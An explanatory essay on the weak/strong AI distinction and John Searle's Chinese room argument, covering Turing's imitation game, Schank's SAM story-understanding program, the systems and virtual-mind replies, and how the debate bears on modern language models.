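# Weak AI, Strong AI and the Chinese Room: Do Machines Understand or Only Imitate?

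## What do "weak AI" and "strong AI" mean?

"Strong AI" and "weak AI" are two views about computers and minds. The question behind them is whether a machine that replies like a person understands what people say to it or only behaves as if it did. Someone who holds strong AI thinks that a computer running the right program understands, just as people do. Someone who holds only weak AI thinks that computers are useful for studying minds, without claiming that computers have minds. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) drew the distinction in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which also introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment against strong AI. Both terms have since gained a second meaning, about how capable a machine is, and people often switch between the two meanings without noticing.

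### Turing's imitation game

The question is older than Searle's terms. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them through typed messages. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the usual version today, a judge chats by text with a computer and a person and has to say which is which. Any topic is allowed. In Turing's sample answers, the respondent declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, then takes half a minute to do a sum and gets it wrong by a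 hundred, much as a person might. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. The game, now known as the Turing test, assesses only what the machine types, and Searle disagreed with Turing that this was enough.

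### A program that answered questions about restaurants

By the late 1970s some researchers said their programs already understood English, within limits. Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) answered questions about short stories. It relied on scripts, which are stored outlines of routine events. In the restaurant script, the customer enters, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

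Wendy Lehnert's 1975 Yale paper, *What Makes SAM Run?*, includes a sample session with SAM. In a story of eight short sentences, John goes to a restaurant, a hostess seats him and gives him a menu, the waiter comes, John orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't describe him eating anything, but when asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster".

SAM did this by matching each sentence to an event in the script and filling the gaps with the events that the script leads one to expect. This produced a causal chain in which each state makes the next action possible and each action brings about the next state. When asked what happened when the hostess handed over the menu, SAM found that event in the chain and printed everything from there to the next event in the story. To answer "why" questions, it used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at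 the top and steps such as ordering and paying underneath. Ordering is the step after getting a menu, so SAM answered that the hostess gave John a menu to let him order.

One of the answers looks cleverer. When asked whether the *waiter* gave John a menu, SAM replied that no, the hostess did. It gave this answer because the script fixes the arrival of a menu but lets the person who brings it vary, and Lehnert's rule was to focus on whatever can vary. By 1975 SAM could also print its own retelling of a story in Chinese.

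Searle gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate it, any reader will answer no, although the story leaves this out. If the man is instead very pleased with the hamburger and tips the waitress well, the reader will answer yes. Searle reports that Schank's machines could answer questions of this sort. The university lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* include a similar session with SAM, without giving its origin. In it, John gets a burnt hamburger and leaves, and the program replies that he didn't pay, because he was angry that it was overdone.

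At Yale, Schank and Abelson (1975) called SAM "capable of using scripts to understand" in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". He was open about how small those domains were. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson granted that nobody could write a script for every possible story. Lehnert gave her own difficult example, in which a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and the customer eats it anyway. The sensible explanation is that the customer didn't know, but no restaurant script supplies it. The slides also record an error by FRUMP, another program of the period, which reported an earthquake when given the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere".

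The earthquake mistake is weak evidence that such programs understood nothing, because a program that misreads a figure of speech may just need more knowledge. Searle's argument doesn't depend on such mistakes, since he was asking about a program whose answers are all good.

### Searle's two definitions, and the two claims inside strong AI

Weak AI, which Searle also called "cautious" AI, treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them. Searle did not object to weak AI. Lehnert's case for SAM fits this description, because she argued that building a computer model forces the researcher to identify the memory processes that people use. One can accept her argument and still think that SAM understands no more than a typewriter does.

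Strong AI is the claim that, in Searle's words, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". "Strong" describes the claim, not the power of the machine. Even a modest program like SAM could be an example of strong AI if the claim were true of it.

Searle finds two separate claims in the position, and for SAM they come to this:

- The machine literally understands the story.
- What the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand stories.

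Strong AI treats the second claim as following from the first, on the grounds that if the program produces understanding, it also explains understanding. But the second claim doesn't necessarily follow. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, yet a jet engine doesn't explain how a sparrow flies. Similarly, a computer might understand stories by a method that no human brain uses, which would make the first claim true and the second false.

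The word "literally" rules out the loose sense in which people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, without believing that it has a mind. Searle means the sense in which he understands English. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understood French less well than English, German less well than French, and Chinese not at all), but he says the computer understands nothing, just as he understands no Chinese. He also accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that think. But he rejects the idea that running a program is enough by itself for thought, whatever the hardware.

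In a footnote, Searle declines to attribute the two claims to Schank himself. He has better evidence that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, believed in strong AI. By his account, they claimed that computers understand in exactly the sense that humans do, and Simon had declared in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create. John McCarthy, another founder, wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that if a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that our children have them, then the mind is everywhere, and the theory can no longer distinguish minds from livers and telephones. This is a fair objection to McCarthy's claim if it is read literally. But "can be said to have" also allows a milder reading, in which talk of beliefs is just a handy way to describe what a thermostat does, and on that reading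 McCarthy doesn't believe in strong AI.

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, thought the label "strong AI" made Searle's target look like a straw man. He restated it as computationalism, a position that many people hold and that is therefore worth refuting. His version has three tenets. The first is that mental states are computational states. The second is that a computational state is the same whatever hardware carries it out, so the details of the brain don't matter. The third is that, because hardware doesn't matter, the only evidence that counts is what the system can do, which makes the Turing test decisive. A person could accept the first two tenets but reject the third, and want to inspect the program before deciding whether the system understands.

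### Syntax, semantics, intentionality, functionalism

Four terms from philosophy and linguistics do most of the work in this debate.

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. A library assistant who can't read Greek can still shelve Greek books correctly by comparing the letters on each spine with a chart of the alphabet.

*Semantics* is what the symbols mean. The letter C on a tap stands for cold in England, but in Italy it stands for *caldo*, which means hot. The shape is the same, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the water is hot or cold. Searle argues that computers have syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shape, but lack semantics.

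*Intentionality* is a technical term for the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. A craving for chocolate has intentionality because it is about chocolate, while a vague unease that isn't about anything in particular lacks it.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to doorstops, which can be rubber wedges or bricks as long as they hold the door open. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing and avoidance, so a creature with no neurons could be in pain. If the roles that matter are roles in processing information, a program can specify them completely and a computer can run that program. Strong AI then follows with little further argument, so an argument against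 strong AI also threatens a popular theory of the human mind.

### Where language models come in

A present-day language model learns from text instead of relying on restaurant scripts written by people. It is a neural network, a huge mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. After "the hamburger arrived burned to a", the next token might be "crisp". The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the network further, on sample conversations and by rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic check confirms, until it answers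 questions and follows instructions. To produce text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Such a model can easily answer questions about Searle's hamburger story. With SAM, one could open the script and see that a programmer had written in the eating. Whatever knowledge of restaurants a language model has is spread across its weights, and no one put it there deliberately. People disagree about whether this difference matters to the question of understanding. Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs.

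### The second meaning

Outside philosophy, "strong AI" now often means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. "Weak AI" then means narrow AI, a system built for one job, such as playing Go or recommending videos. "Strong" sounds like a measure of power, which helps explain the shift in meaning. Some writers use "strong AI" for a conscious machine. This is closer to Searle's meaning, though his 1980 paper was about understanding and he made consciousness central only later.

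The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Narrow ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not understand** | SAM, as Searle saw it | A machine that can do any intellectual job a person can, and understands none of it |
| **Understands because of its program** | SAM, as a believer in strong AI would see it | A machine that can do any such job and understands what it is doing |

SAM appears twice in the first column because the two sides agree on what it could do. People tend to overlook the top right cell. Suppose engineers build a system that drafts contracts, proves theorems and gives good advice about a failing marriage. It would be general by any reasonable standard, but that alone wouldn't put it in the bottom row. General ability is defined only by what a system can do, while strong AI in Searle's sense is a claim about whether the system understands. Someone who agrees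 with Searle can therefore expect such a machine next year without changing their view. A system might also understand very few things, as a dog presumably understands its dinner bowl and its lead, and be useless for everything else.

The argument over whether the best language models already amount to AGI is entirely about what the models can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that standard, people who say AGI has arrived point to the professional exams models have passed and the working software they have written, while people who say it hasn't point to long jobs that still need a person to step in. More testing could settle that dispute, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a model understood the exams it passed.

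## How does the Chinese room argument work?

Searle proposed testing any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory describes. According to strong AI, understanding a story is just running the right program. So he imagined running such a program himself, by hand, on stories in a language he couldn't read.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for matching it to the other two and for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He understands the rules and can follow them by recognising the symbols by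 their shapes alone. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) gives an example of such a rule: find a certain squiggle in one basket and put it next to a certain squoggle from another.

The people outside the room call the first batch of symbols a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols the man hands back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the program". The man never hears these names, which are the parts of Schank's SAM. If the story is the one about the burnt hamburger and the question is whether the customer ate it, the man hands back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story is about a hamburger.

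The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Once he has practised enough and the programmers have improved the rules enough, his Chinese answers become as good as his English ones. Nobody who only reads the answers could tell that he doesn't know a word of Chinese. In the 1990 version, the people outside ask for his favourite colour, and he hands back a sentence that means his favourite is blue but he also likes green a lot, without knowing that he has expressed a preference.

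Searle compares the man's work in English and in Chinese. The man answers questions in both languages, and to anyone outside the room his answers seem equally good. He knows what the English words mean, but in Chinese he has only the program, and following it hasn't given him that knowledge. Searle concludes that the man understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and that Schank's computer understands nothing of its stories either, because it has nothing the man lacks.

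Searle is more careful about strong AI's other claim, that the program explains how people understand. A believer could say that reading English is also symbol-shuffling, just more of it. Searle finds this incredible and says nobody has given a reason to believe it, but he admits he hasn't shown it to be false. So the comparison leaves open the possibility that our brains run programs when we read, and that these programs contribute to our understanding.

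According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of the Chinese room thought experiment appeared in earlier work. Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716, imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand, and he wrote one that let a person play chess without knowing the game. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

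Dneprov's hero reaches much the same conclusion as Searle, that a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. But each student does only a small part of the work, so it's no surprise that none of them understands the Portuguese. Searle gives the whole job to one person, who can then tell us whether he understood.

### The narrow argument

Two different arguments go by the name "Chinese room". The narrow one depends directly on the story, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by drawing a false consequence from it:

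1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. A believer in strong AI seems committed to the words "any computing system", because on that view the hardware makes no difference. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If that counts as a computer, so does a man following a rule book. Anyone who replies that only electronic computers come to understand is admitting that something besides the program matters.

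But the argument has a weak point, because Searle assumes that if running the program produces any understanding, the man will be the one who has it. The most common reply is that the understanding would belong to the whole system, of which the man is only a part.

The premise about Searle himself also has to hold for every possible program. Strong AI requires only that *some* program produces understanding, so he couldn't refute it just by running SAM and learning no Chinese. His opponents can therefore give him any program they like, he says, and he will still understand nothing. This makes the argument so general that no improvement in programming could get round it. It also means that Searle was asking his readers in 1980 to judge what it would be like to run programs far more advanced than any yet written.

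A person could in principle run such a program, because each step of a digital computer's work can be done with pencil and paper. But a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it produces. With 100 billion weights, a person doing one operation a second without rest would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token.

Philosophers disagree about whether the room's slowness matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it can't fend for itself. Tim Maudlin answered that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking. Maudlin seems right, at least about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never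 understood English. But the time scale is a reason to be wary of the thought experiment, since nobody has reliable intuitions about what a calculation lasting thousands of years could produce.

The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Searle concludes too quickly that the man doesn't understand Chinese, just because this seems obvious. People sometimes know things without being aware that they know them, so perhaps the man understands Chinese unconsciously. But the evidence against this goes beyond how things seem to him. If we asked him in English what the Chinese story was about, he couldn't even say that it took place in a restaurant. If we showed him a hamburger and asked him to pick out the Chinese word for it, he could only guess. A person who understood both languages could do these things easily. It's safe to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese in any ordinary sense, and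 the dispute is over how much follows from that.

### The broad argument

Searle restated the argument many times before his death in September 2025, at the age of 93. From 1984 he also gave it in a form that doesn't mention the room. Searle called the premises "axioms" in 1990, and they come to this:

1. Programs are purely formal (they have syntax).
2. Human minds have contents (they have semantics).
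3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to guarantee it.
4. Therefore a program by itself is neither a mind nor enough to guarantee one.

This is broader than the claim about Chinese, because it covers perceiving, thinking and everything else a mind does with content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says the thought experiment is usually understood to support one premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The man in the room has all the syntax but understands none of the meaning, so he serves as an example of syntax without semantics.

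Few people deny that minds have contents. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, for example, words go through his head, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. But he reports meeting critics who say that "semantics" is a prescientific illusion and that brains contain only more syntax. Anyone who accepts this can reject the argument, but must also say that nobody has ever thought *about* an election, which is hard to believe.

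The broad argument depends mostly on the claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics, which Searle didn't think needed much defence. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he called it a "simple logical truth", and in 1990 he said that at one level it is true by definition. Syntax and semantics are different by definition, but that doesn't show that syntax can't determine semantics. The lengths of a triangle's sides are different from its angles, yet fixing the three lengths also fixes the angles. Searle therefore needs the Chinese room thought experiment to support his premise, so every doubt about who or what in the room might understand is also a doubt about the broad argument.

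Searle also supports the argument by pointing out that the same symbols can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose the man gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window takes them to be predictions about the stock market. Searle asks which meaning the system is "giving off". He thinks that nothing in the symbols determines the answer, and that they mean whatever someone takes them to mean. He had made a similar point in 1980 about a computer that prints "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2 equals?". The programmer and the user take "4" to stand for a number, but for the computer it doesn't stand for anything.

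Philosophers distinguish between derived and intrinsic intentionality. A shopping list is about eggs because people use and read it that way, while a thought about eggs doesn't need a reader. Some early critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are real Chinese and therefore have meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle replied that the symbols have only derived meaning, which exists in the minds of the Chinese speakers outside.

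The chess example is less convincing than it looks. Declaring that one squiggle means "knight" is easy, but it's much harder to find a single scheme that also turns hours of conversation about restaurants into a series of legal chess games, and most likely no simple scheme exists. Codebreakers rely on similar limits. Even a few dozen letters in a simple substitution cipher usually have only one solution that makes sense. The pattern of the symbols limits what they could mean far more than Searle allows.

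He could answer that the codebreaker already knows about the world and uses that knowledge to break the cipher, whereas the man in the room just sees squiggles. That's a reasonable answer, but it returns to what the man understands, so the existence of alternative readings no longer adds anything to the argument.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who wrote a companion article to Searle's in 1990, thought it was too early to declare the premise true. In their analogy, as Searle describes it, someone shakes a bar magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Only later research could explain the mistake. Research might likewise show that semantics comes from syntax, even if no understanding is apparent inside the Chinese room. Searle replied that magnets and light have physical powers for scientists to investigate, but symbols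 as such have none. He said a symbol, as a symbol, can only bring about the program's next step when the machine is running. In his view, everything relevant about 0s and 1s is already known.

### Is a running program only syntax?

This reply depends on treating a program as something abstract, which is reasonable for a program written on paper. But Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even a simple addition. It has to run, and a running program is a physical process in which voltage changes cause other voltage changes. Strong AI was always a claim about running programs. According to this objection, Searle established something about abstract rules and then drew a conclusion about working machines.

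David Chalmers made the same point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, because people do make cakes by following recipes. The recipe on the page isn't crumbly, but the cake someone makes by following it with flour, butter and an oven is.

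Searle could reply that the crumbliness comes partly from the flour and butter, since following the same steps with sand and glue won't make a cake. Strong AI is the view that the ingredients don't matter, so its defenders can't appeal to a property that depends on them. Searle made the general point as a dilemma in his reply to the Churchlands. If "program" means the abstract rules, it has no physical powers. If it means the rules together with the physics of a particular machine, the machine might well produce various effects, such as the heat and humming noise his own computers gave off, but those effects come from the physics and strong AI is still false.

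But a running program gives a machine a particular causal organisation, which determines which states lead to which others and what the machine would have done with different input. This organisation is physical, since it controls what happens next, yet a silicon chip and a set of water pipes could share it. Chalmers calls a property an "organisational invariant" if it depends only on this organisation. Crumbliness isn't one, as the sand cake shows. If understanding is one, then any machine that runs the right program will understand, whatever it is made of.

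Chalmers's parody weakens Searle's argument by showing that "running a program can't be enough for a mind" doesn't follow directly from "programs are formal". But it doesn't show that running a program *is* enough. Chalmers would still need a separate reason to think that understanding depends on organisation alone, and Searle would need a separate reason to think that it doesn't.

### What Searle did not claim

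Searle denied only that a program could be enough by itself to make a machine think. People often take him to have said that machines can't think at all, but he counted brains as thinking machines. At the end of the 1980 paper, he also allowed that people could build a thinking machine if they duplicated the causes of thought, possibly with a different chemistry from ours. He even allowed that a digital computer could think in a trivial sense, because a human brain can be described as a computer running a program.

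In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle denied ever holding that being made of transistors would keep a computer from being conscious. He thought any conscious system would need whatever powers let a brain cause consciousness, and he left open what else might have them.

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he did not claim that computers could always be told apart from people. When critics described a robot whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a human's, Searle agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to credit the robot with thoughts about the world, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should change our minds if we found out that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

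In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument as useless because, he said, a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction. That objection is much weaker now that anyone can have a fluent conversation with a chatbot in Chinese. Searle assumed this fluency from the start, so a better chatbot is no evidence against his argument.

Searle insisted that strong AI is the view that suitably programmed computers *must* be thinking, not just that they *might* be, because running the program is all that thinking amounts to. To refute this view, he needs only one case where the program runs and no understanding results. Such a case wouldn't show that no computer understands anything. A particular machine could run the same program as the man in the room and understand because of something else about it.

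In 1980 Searle said that the computer's understanding is zero. That conclusion needs a further premise, that a computer has nothing besides its program that could give it understanding. Searle thought this was plainly true. In 1990 he wrote that it was logically possible for his computers to give off consciousness along with heat and humming, but that scientifically the idea was "out of the question". He also said that the Chinese room wasn't meant to refute that idea. People who cite the room as proof that a language model understands nothing are therefore relying on the further premise, which Searle accepted but didn't derive from the thought experiment.

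The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt used this gap in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agreed that Searle had refuted what they called "logical" strong AI, the claim that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended an "empirical" version, the claim that people can program a computer to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding, and they thought some existing programs already did. Searle would have called this a change of subject, since he defined strong AI as the logical version. But someone who wants to know whether a particular machine understands may care more about the empirical one.

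### Simulation and duplication

Searle thought that believers in strong AI confused simulation with duplication. A simulation reproduces the form of a process, while a duplicate has the same effects as the original. Nobody supposes, Searle wrote, that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us all drenched. He saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He later added that you can't digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion.

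The examples work well against the idea that a sufficiently detailed simulation becomes the real thing. A weather model that tracks every cubic metre of air is no wetter than one that tracks every cubic kilometre. If understanding is like wetness, adding detail to a simulation of the brain would not make it understand either.

For some activities, though, the simulation seems as good as the original. If a program simulates a clerk adding up a restaurant bill, the total it prints is a real total, and the customer can pay it. If a program that simulates a chess player checkmates you, you have lost a real game of chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises similar questions about things that are normally biological. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and it would be odd to tell someone with artificial legs that they only simulate walking.

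Searle anticipated the arithmetic example and argued that the difference between simulation and duplication matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst. A computer can print "I love you, Suzy" without loving anyone, and in his view it can print "4" without thinking about a number. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and held that people do the adding, using the machines. One could likewise say that a chess computer produces moves but only its human opponent is trying to win.

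This position is consistent, but it splits adding into arriving at the right total, which the machine does as well as any clerk, and having numbers in mind, which Searle says it doesn't do. A simulated storm can't be split this way, because it produces no rain at all. With mental activities, some of what matters survives the simulation intact, and the argument is about the rest. We can't determine from fires and rainstorms which part understanding belongs to. Those examples show that simulating a thing doesn't *always* duplicate it, and the bill and the chess game suggest that sometimes it does.

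Searle thought people treat minds differently from storms because they believe that brains and computers both process information and storms don't. He replied that "information processing" can mean two things. It can mean what people do when they think about a sum or a story, which a computer doesn't do because it only manipulates symbols. Or it can mean taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, which stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes do as well.

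The second half of that reply overlooks a difference between the program and a stomach or a hurricane. You can describe a hurricane as processing information, but you can't use it to find out whether the customer ate the hamburger. A program that answers such questions has to go into different states when the hamburger is burnt and when it is delicious, and those differences have to lead to the right answers. Searle would say that the states are about a hamburger only to an observer. Even so, the program keeps track of what happened in the story, which neither a stomach nor a hurricane does.

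## Could the whole system understand when the man does not?

The man in the room has a large ledger of rules, scratch paper for calculations, and stores of Chinese symbols. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a whole system, and the system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle labelled this reply "Berkeley", after the university where he had heard it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out the instructions. Someone can say that a computer understands Chinese without saying that this chip does. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a similar point about brains. We say that people understand English, not that their brains do, although the brain does the work. She thought looking for understanding in the man was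 the same kind of mistake as saying that a brain understands English.

### Memorising the rules

Searle replied by putting the whole system inside the man. Suppose the man memorises the ledger and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors. He still doesn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of the man. Searle was almost embarrassed to give this answer, because he found it hard to see how anyone could think that a man who doesn't understand Chinese and some bits of paper might together understand it.

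But the conclusion doesn't follow just because the system is part of the man, since something can be true of a part and false of the whole. For example, a man's heart weighs about 300 grams, but the man weighs far more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland made this objection using the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in our brains enable us to do this by solving tensor equations, a difficult kind of mathematics, although few cricketers could solve one on paper. Likewise, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese although Searle doesn't.

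Searle could dispute the cricket example, since he doesn't believe that an adding machine literally adds, and he could say the same of a module in the brain. But the heart example is enough to show that the inference is invalid. Searle needs a reason to think that understanding, unlike weight, can't belong to part of a person without belonging to the person.

The view that the whole system understands has some merit. If part of Anna's brain works out that the man at the door is her brother, we say that Anna has recognised him. But we say this because she can use the result, for example to greet him or hide. The man who has memorised the rules can't use the Chinese in this way. If someone tells him in Chinese that his coat is on fire, he will follow the rules and write the Chinese for "Thank you, I'll put it out at once", but he won't act on the warning.

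The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole argued that the man doesn't become the system when he memorises it. They compared him to someone with multiple personalities, one of whom speaks only English and the other only Chinese. The English speaker doesn't know what the Chinese replies mean, but this doesn't show that nobody understands them.

Searle had considered a version of this idea, in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another.

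It isn't clear how Searle could know this. If you ask the man in Chinese what a hamburger is, you get as good a description as a native speaker would give, but if you show him the Chinese word for it and ask in English what it means, he says he has no idea. Searle may be right that the Chinese answer is mere output, but by memorising the rules he has learned only what it is like to do the Chinese subsystem's work, which doesn't give him a view from inside it.

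Searle also said that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, since the man carries out every step by following English rules. Multiple personality differs in this respect, because neither person produces the other by following instructions. In a related thought experiment, Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing, including squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced someone who understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, they could make up a person who understood English and knew no Chinese. The thought experiment shows that a worker can be conscious of every step and still be wrong about what the work produces.

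### The stomach

Searle also argued that the systems reply would make understanding far too common. The only reason he could find for thinking that a subsystem in him understood Chinese was that he had the right inputs and outputs and a program in between. But his stomach also has inputs and outputs, and at some level of description it runs any number of programs. By the same reasoning, Searle said, his stomach, heart and liver would all understand something.

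Searle anticipated the objection that the Chinese system handles information while the stomach handles food. He replied that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the programmers and the people who read the answers, who could treat digestion as information too if they liked.

Anyone who tried to read a stomach's gurgles as language would find it as difficult as reading the man's Chinese as a series of chess games. After hearing Tuesday's gurgles, they could devise a code that translated them into sensible sentences. But if they put a new question to the stomach on Wednesday, by feeding it whatever the code prescribed, its reply would translate as nonsense. An ordinary Chinese dictionary existed before the man began, and it gives sensible translations of his answers whatever people ask him. Searle said there was no principled way to separate the two cases, but this difference seems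 to provide one.

Anyone who offers the Chinese system's good answers as proof that it understands is assuming that the Turing test is adequate, which Searle's story was meant to put in doubt. He accused the systems reply of begging the question for this reason, and the criticism is fair against someone who claims to know that the system understands. But his critics don't have to claim that much. Searle set out to show that running a program can't be enough for understanding, so they only have to point out that his story leaves open whether something other than the man understands. The philosopher Michael Shaffer reached a similar verdict in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the familiar versions of the systems reply begged the question, but that a version claiming only that understanding could emerge from complex symbol manipulation succeeded.

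### A mind created by the program

The virtual mind reply gives up the claim that the system understands and holds instead that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested this when Searle's argument first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. As a rough analogy, one video game console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but nobody concludes that the console is both clever and stupid.

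The philosopher John Haugeland thought Searle had imagined the wrong thing. Searle asked what it would be like to carry out the operations that make up another mind, but there is no reason why the person doing this should share that mind's thoughts. Maudlin made the same complaint in 1989, writing that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

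Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room, developed the reply by considering the content of the answers. Schank's program only had to answer questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers wouldn't give the man's height or his breakfast, because his memories and opinions have no influence on them. Cole argued that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man.

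He then supposed that the same program also answers questions in Korean. Say that people who write in Chinese get replies from a nurse who grew up in Chengdu and says she knows no Korean. People who write in Korean get replies from a retired fisherman in Busan who says he knows no Chinese. The two have different memories and disagree about politics. Cole's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If someone understands the Chinese questions, that person knows Chinese but not Korean.
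2. If someone understands the Korean questions, that person knows Korean but not Chinese.
3. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so these are two different people.
4. The man is only one person, and the system he belongs to is only one system. Neither can be identical to both the nurse and the fisherman, and there is no reason to pick one of them over the other.

So if there are minds here, they aren't the man or the system. Cole concluded that minds in general are more abstract than the physical things that realise them.

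The argument explains how Searle could be right about the man and wrong about strong AI, but it is conditional throughout. A novelist can write letters from a nurse and a fisherman who disagree about everything, and we don't think either character is a real person. The nurse and the fisherman in the room could be fictional in the same way. The room is stranger than the novel, though, because the novelist understands both letters and the man understands neither. The programmers are the nearest thing to an author, but they didn't write the answers and may not know what the next one will be. Searle would say that the letters get their meaning from their readers.

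Harnad defended Searle against both replies and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scornfully dismissed virtual minds as a heroic resort to metaphysics. Common sense supports him, since nobody expects memorising a telephone directory to create a second mind. But a telephone directory can't hold a conversation, and the feat of memory that Searle imagines is unlike any that people perform, so it's hard to say what it would do to the man. Learning the weights of a 100-billion-weight language model at one number a second, for example, would take more than 3,000 years.

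Harnad also followed Searle in linking understanding to conscious feeling. If he is right, a virtual mind that understood Chinese would have to have experiences, and the man's head would contain two streams of consciousness. This is harder to believe than that it contains two sets of abilities. The virtual mind is easier to accept if understanding does not require consciousness, because it could then understand Chinese without feeling anything.

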